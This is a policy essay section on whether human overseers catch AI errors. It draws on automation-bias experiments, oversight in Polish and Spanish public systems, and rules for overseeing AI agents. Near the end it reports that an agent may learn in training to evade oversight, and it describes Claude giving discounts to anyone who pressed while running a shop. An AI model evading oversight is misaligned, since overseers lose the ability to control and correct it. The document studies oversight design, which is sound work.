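Article 14 of the AI Act is stronger on design because it is the only rule in the table that lists what an overseer must be able to do with the software, including interpreting a score correctly and stopping the system. The Act requires the supplier to make this possible. In Canada, an official may have to make the final decision from a screen that shows only a number, unless the department bought better software. The 2025 US memo no longer mentions automation bias.

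The AI Act covers far more organisations than the Canadian and US rules, which apply only to federal bodies. From December 2027, a bank in Vienna that uses AI to score loan applicants will need a competent person to oversee the system, but neither the Canadian directive nor the US memo requires this of a bank in Toronto or Chicago.

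## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

Rules that put people in charge of AI rest on an argument that lawmakers seldom spell out:

1. Machines make errors.
2. People can recognise these errors.
3. People act on what they recognise.
4. In doing so, they remove more errors than they add.

If all four premises are true, a legal requirement for human oversight reduces harm. In the benefits office, the case handler helps a wrongly flagged claimant only if they notice that the score is wrong and clear the claim. The office's decisions improve overall only if the handler corrects more errors than they introduce.

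Some requirements for human involvement have other purposes. Dignity may entitle a claimant to a hearing from a person, even if that person decides less accurately than the software. But Article 14 of the AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks, so it depends on the argument. Nobody seriously disputes that machines make errors, but the evidence on the other premises is much less reassuring.

### Spotting a wrong answer

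Experiments on automation bias usually give people advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

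The machine's authority may not be why people follow its wrong advice. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy under either label. A handler might therefore follow a colleague's mistaken note on the file just as easily.

Recent studies of pathologists report fewer such errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, they corrected a wrong judgement on the AI's advice. The 7 per cent understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was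 right. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a diagnostic model, run by its developers. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help. Accuracy fell after the model's advice in 32 readings, and 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a model error. Overall, the pathologists were clearly more accurate with the model than without it.

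These pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, unlike the Dutch officials in the childcare benefits scandal or a handler who sees only a fraud score.

Most experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which the machine fails to raise an alarm and the person doesn't notice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limit. It measured only how often people switched to an AI's wrong answer, and the rates were 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. A benefits office that tested its handlers this way would learn how they treat wrong flags, but not whether they notice claims that the software wrongly let through.

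### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

On accuracy alone, an overseer is worth having if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in Nature Human Behaviour, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23).

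The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. AI improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly enough to put the average assisted person ahead of 70 per cent of unassisted ones. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may be wrong.

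The 2024 review also found that human-AI combinations gained when people were better at the task than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. For example, suppose the software decides 90 of 100 claims correctly and a handler overrules it ten times. If the handler fixes three errors but reverses seven correct decisions, the office ends up with 86 correct decisions. As software improves, a person who checks every output is more likely to reduce accuracy.

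That conclusion has limits. A handler who is less accurate overall can still be worth having if they overrule the score only when they have information that the software lacks, such as that the claimant was in hospital. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways. The experiments measured task performance, often with people using AI as an assistant, and few resemble supervising the same system for years.

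### A warning that did not help recruiters

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight directly on the kind of decisions that the AI Act treats as high-risk. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well.

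In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in the same two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if their choices performed well. A third had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while the generic AI led its users to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. Users of the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and had shown them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

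This result casts doubt on whether the Article 14 requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias will be effective. The experiment is not an exact test, because users were warned about the system's bias and not about their own tendency to rely on it. But a warning about a specific defect should help more than a general reminder to be careful, and this one did not protect the applicants.

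The professionals often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the professionals' behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that the professionals overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. The results support this less well, because those preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it. The experiment does show that a biased system can shift outcomes even among people who often ignore it.

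Real recruiters might take more care, since the stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers, but they might also take less. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They wanted instructions on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

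### Poland's employment offices

People may recognise an error and still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". About a third fell into the lowest profile, which excluded them from most forms of support. The offices made correction laborious. Unemployed people had no right to appeal their profile, but counsellors could change it.

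Polish counsellors corrected the system's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to 2015 labour ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, gives a similar early figure of just under 1 per cent. The rate later remained below 4 per cent. However, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had corrected a result at least once, so about half knew how to do it and were occasionally willing to.

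A counsellor who changed a profile had to enter a justification, and the software warned that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if a change later proved wrong.

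But counsellors could influence a profile before the software calculated it, because they asked the questions and entered most of the answers. The form had no box for homelessness as an obstacle to work. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and one strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. In a later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff critical of the algorithm often worked around it without openly correcting it.

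The official override rate therefore understates how much control the counsellors had. That control did not protect the unemployed, however, because they could not see which answers a counsellor had ticked. The Austrian judges wanted to know how strongly counsellors would depend on a similar calculation, and they would have learned little about this from an override rate alone.

### Spain's scores for the risk of domestic violence

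The Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines which protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database.

Spanish police reportedly keep VioGén's automatic risk score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish foundation, gives this figure, as does The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries New York Times reporting and attributes it to officials. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study, so all three sources may be repeating one old measurement. Spain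 has since changed the scale, and the Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025* (2025) lists four risk levels under a 2025 protocol. There seems to be no published override rate for the new version.

Some women were harmed again or killed after officers kept the system's score. The Star reports that 14 per cent of women rated at low risk, and 8 per cent of those at negligible risk, reported being harmed again. A judicial review of 98 homicides found that 55 of the women killed had one of these two ratings. These deaths do not show how often officers should have raised a score, because that would require comparing the women killed with women who had the same rating and similar circumstances but were not attacked. If most women are rated at low or negligible risk, many of the deaths will be among them even if the system ranks risk fairly well.

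The 95 per cent also includes officers who thought the score too high but were not allowed to lower it. According to the auditors, in a remark reposted in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. The software does not become more accurate when the police are busy, so the officers must be missing or ignoring some cases in which they would otherwise have raised the score.

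### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. The Polish and Spanish cases also show that staff may influence the result through the data they enter, or may be free to change it in only one direction. The rate alone, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether staff review the results carefully or rubber-stamp them.

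Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 fraud flags, of which 100 are wrong, and the handlers in each office clear 50.

| | Handlers who read the files | Handlers who pick at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overruled | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong flags caught | 50 | About 5 |
| Correct flags overruled | 0 | About 45 |
| Wrong flags that remain | 50 | About 95 |

Telling the two offices apart requires knowing which flags were wrong. An independent team could thoroughly investigate a random sample of files. The office could also slip in test files with known answers, as airports do when they project images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. Neither method is cheap, but a few hundred files would be enough to distinguish an office that catches half of the errors from one that catches one in twenty.

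### Evidence before use

In 2022 the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee such systems effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who checks it.

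Green proposed to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the agency's case. The benefits office could test its oversight by having handlers assess old claims, some with deliberately wrong scores, under their normal caseload. If they caught only ten of every 100 wrong scores, the office could not rely on them to correct the software's errors.

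The proposal has practical problems. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the office would have to repeat the measurement after launch. The office may also not know whether it decided its old claims correctly, since a claimant it refused for fraud may have been honest. And nobody requires the office to measure the mistakes that handlers make without software, so a strict burden of proof could keep a worse human procedure in place only because it was there first. Comparing the new arrangement with the old one would be fairer than demanding that oversight meet an absolute standard.

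Later evidence supports Green's criticism of human oversight better than it supports the proposed solution. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the 2026 meta-analysis both cast doubt on the assumption that adding a person makes decisions better or fairer. No one seems to have tested whether agencies would choose better systems if they had to prove beforehand that their oversight works. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias comes closest to such a requirement, but a software company's test cannot show how tired the handlers in a particular office will be.

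### Who takes the blame

Ineffective oversight can still provide someone to blame. Green warned that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The blame then falls on the person nearest the machine, whom Elish describes as a "moral crumple zone".

Blame also affects whether people correct errors. A Polish counsellor who changed a profile left a written reason that the ministry could later question, while one who accepted a wrong profile left no such record. Under such rules, agreeing with the machine is safest, even for someone who suspects it is wrong. Blame could also encourage people to override the machine. A Spanish officer who feared responsibility for a death might raise every score, and the women in most danger would have to share police protection with everyone else.

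A simple remedy would be to require overseers to justify agreeing with the machine as fully as disagreeing with it, at least in a sample of cases. This would take time, which is what overseers lack most. The alternative is to shift responsibility to those who choose the software and set the caseload.

According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have encouraged companies to describe their products as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

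### Agents that act in many quick steps

The experiments and national systems described so far involve one output at a time, such as a score or a suggested diagnosis. An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human involvement. In the benefits office, an agent might search registers, write to claimants, request medical records and prepare decisions. If it takes 40 steps on each of 300 claims a day, a person who spends ten seconds checking each of the 12,000 steps would need more than 33 hours to check one day's work.

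*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system in real time and can stop it or reverse what it does. An automatic stop works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has sent a claimant's medical file to the wrong employer.

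The main example is a small shop that Anthropic let its AI model Claude run in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and by the end of the month the shop had lost money. Newer models do better, but the example still shows how harm can build up from steps that would each look minor to an overseer.

Gardhouse and colleagues also contend that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which can include those measures. Vague instructions would still leave a serious gap.

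In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving most oversight to before and after the agent's work. The person in charge first sets rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent then acts within these limits. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the rules for the next round.

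At the benefits office, the rules might let the agent request missing documents but forbid it to suspend a payment, and require it to pass on any claim in which two registers contradict each other. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets such rules must answer for the results even when not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. That would make the director more responsible than the handler on duty when something goes wrong.

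This proposal is philosophical and has several acknowledged weaknesses. The rules may omit something important, the agent may misapply them or fail to comply, and the inspection may miss the damage. People who are poor at spotting one wrong score may be no better at finding a problem in a log of 12,000 steps.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also warn that an agent may learn in training to evade oversight. They want systems outside the AI model to enforce limits on what an agent may do. In the office, the payment system could reject any order to suspend a benefit unless a handler had approved the order, so the safeguard would not depend on the agent's obedience. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically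 on agents.

Under Finland's law on automated decisions, the processing rules are written beforehand, which already resembles oversight set up in advance. But the law relies on software that applies those rules exactly, whereas an agent built on a language model interprets its instructions. So a Finnish office could probably use such an agent to prepare a file but not to decide the claim.

### Conditions that help, and the laws that require them

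Research supports some forms of oversight more than others. The table pairs each of the main conditions with the closest requirement in a member state's law.

| Condition | Evidence | Closest national requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The person is better at the task than the machine | Gains in the 2024 meta-analysis | None, although Germany requires authorities to consider reported facts that the machine would miss |
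| People and software do different parts of the work | Better results in the 2026 update, but exploratory | Finland: a person assesses whatever needs individual consideration |
| The AI explains its output | People gained more from AI in the 2026 update, also exploratory | France: doctors have access to a device's data and results, and designers must make its workings understandable |
| Disagreeing takes little effort and carries no penalty | The experiment with 2,784 people, and experience in Poland | Protection of overseers on work platforms, where states have transposed the EU directive |
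| There is enough time for each case | Fewer corrections by overworked Spanish officers, and worse estimates by pathologists in a hurry | No minimum time or maximum caseload |
| Overseers learn whether they were right | Recruiters and bankers asked for it, but no test of its effect | None, although Finland monitors the quality of automated decisions |

Only the first three rows are supported by evidence that meeting the condition improves results. For effort, penalties and time, the studies mostly show what goes wrong without the condition, which is weaker support but still a good reason to act.

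The AI Act's requirements for deployers will fill part of the gap from December 2027. National laws add individual conditions in particular fields. Italy, which reserves the widest range of decisions to people, requires public bodies to train their staff but does not guarantee them time or feedback. None of these laws requires an office to find out how many of the machine's errors its overseers catch.
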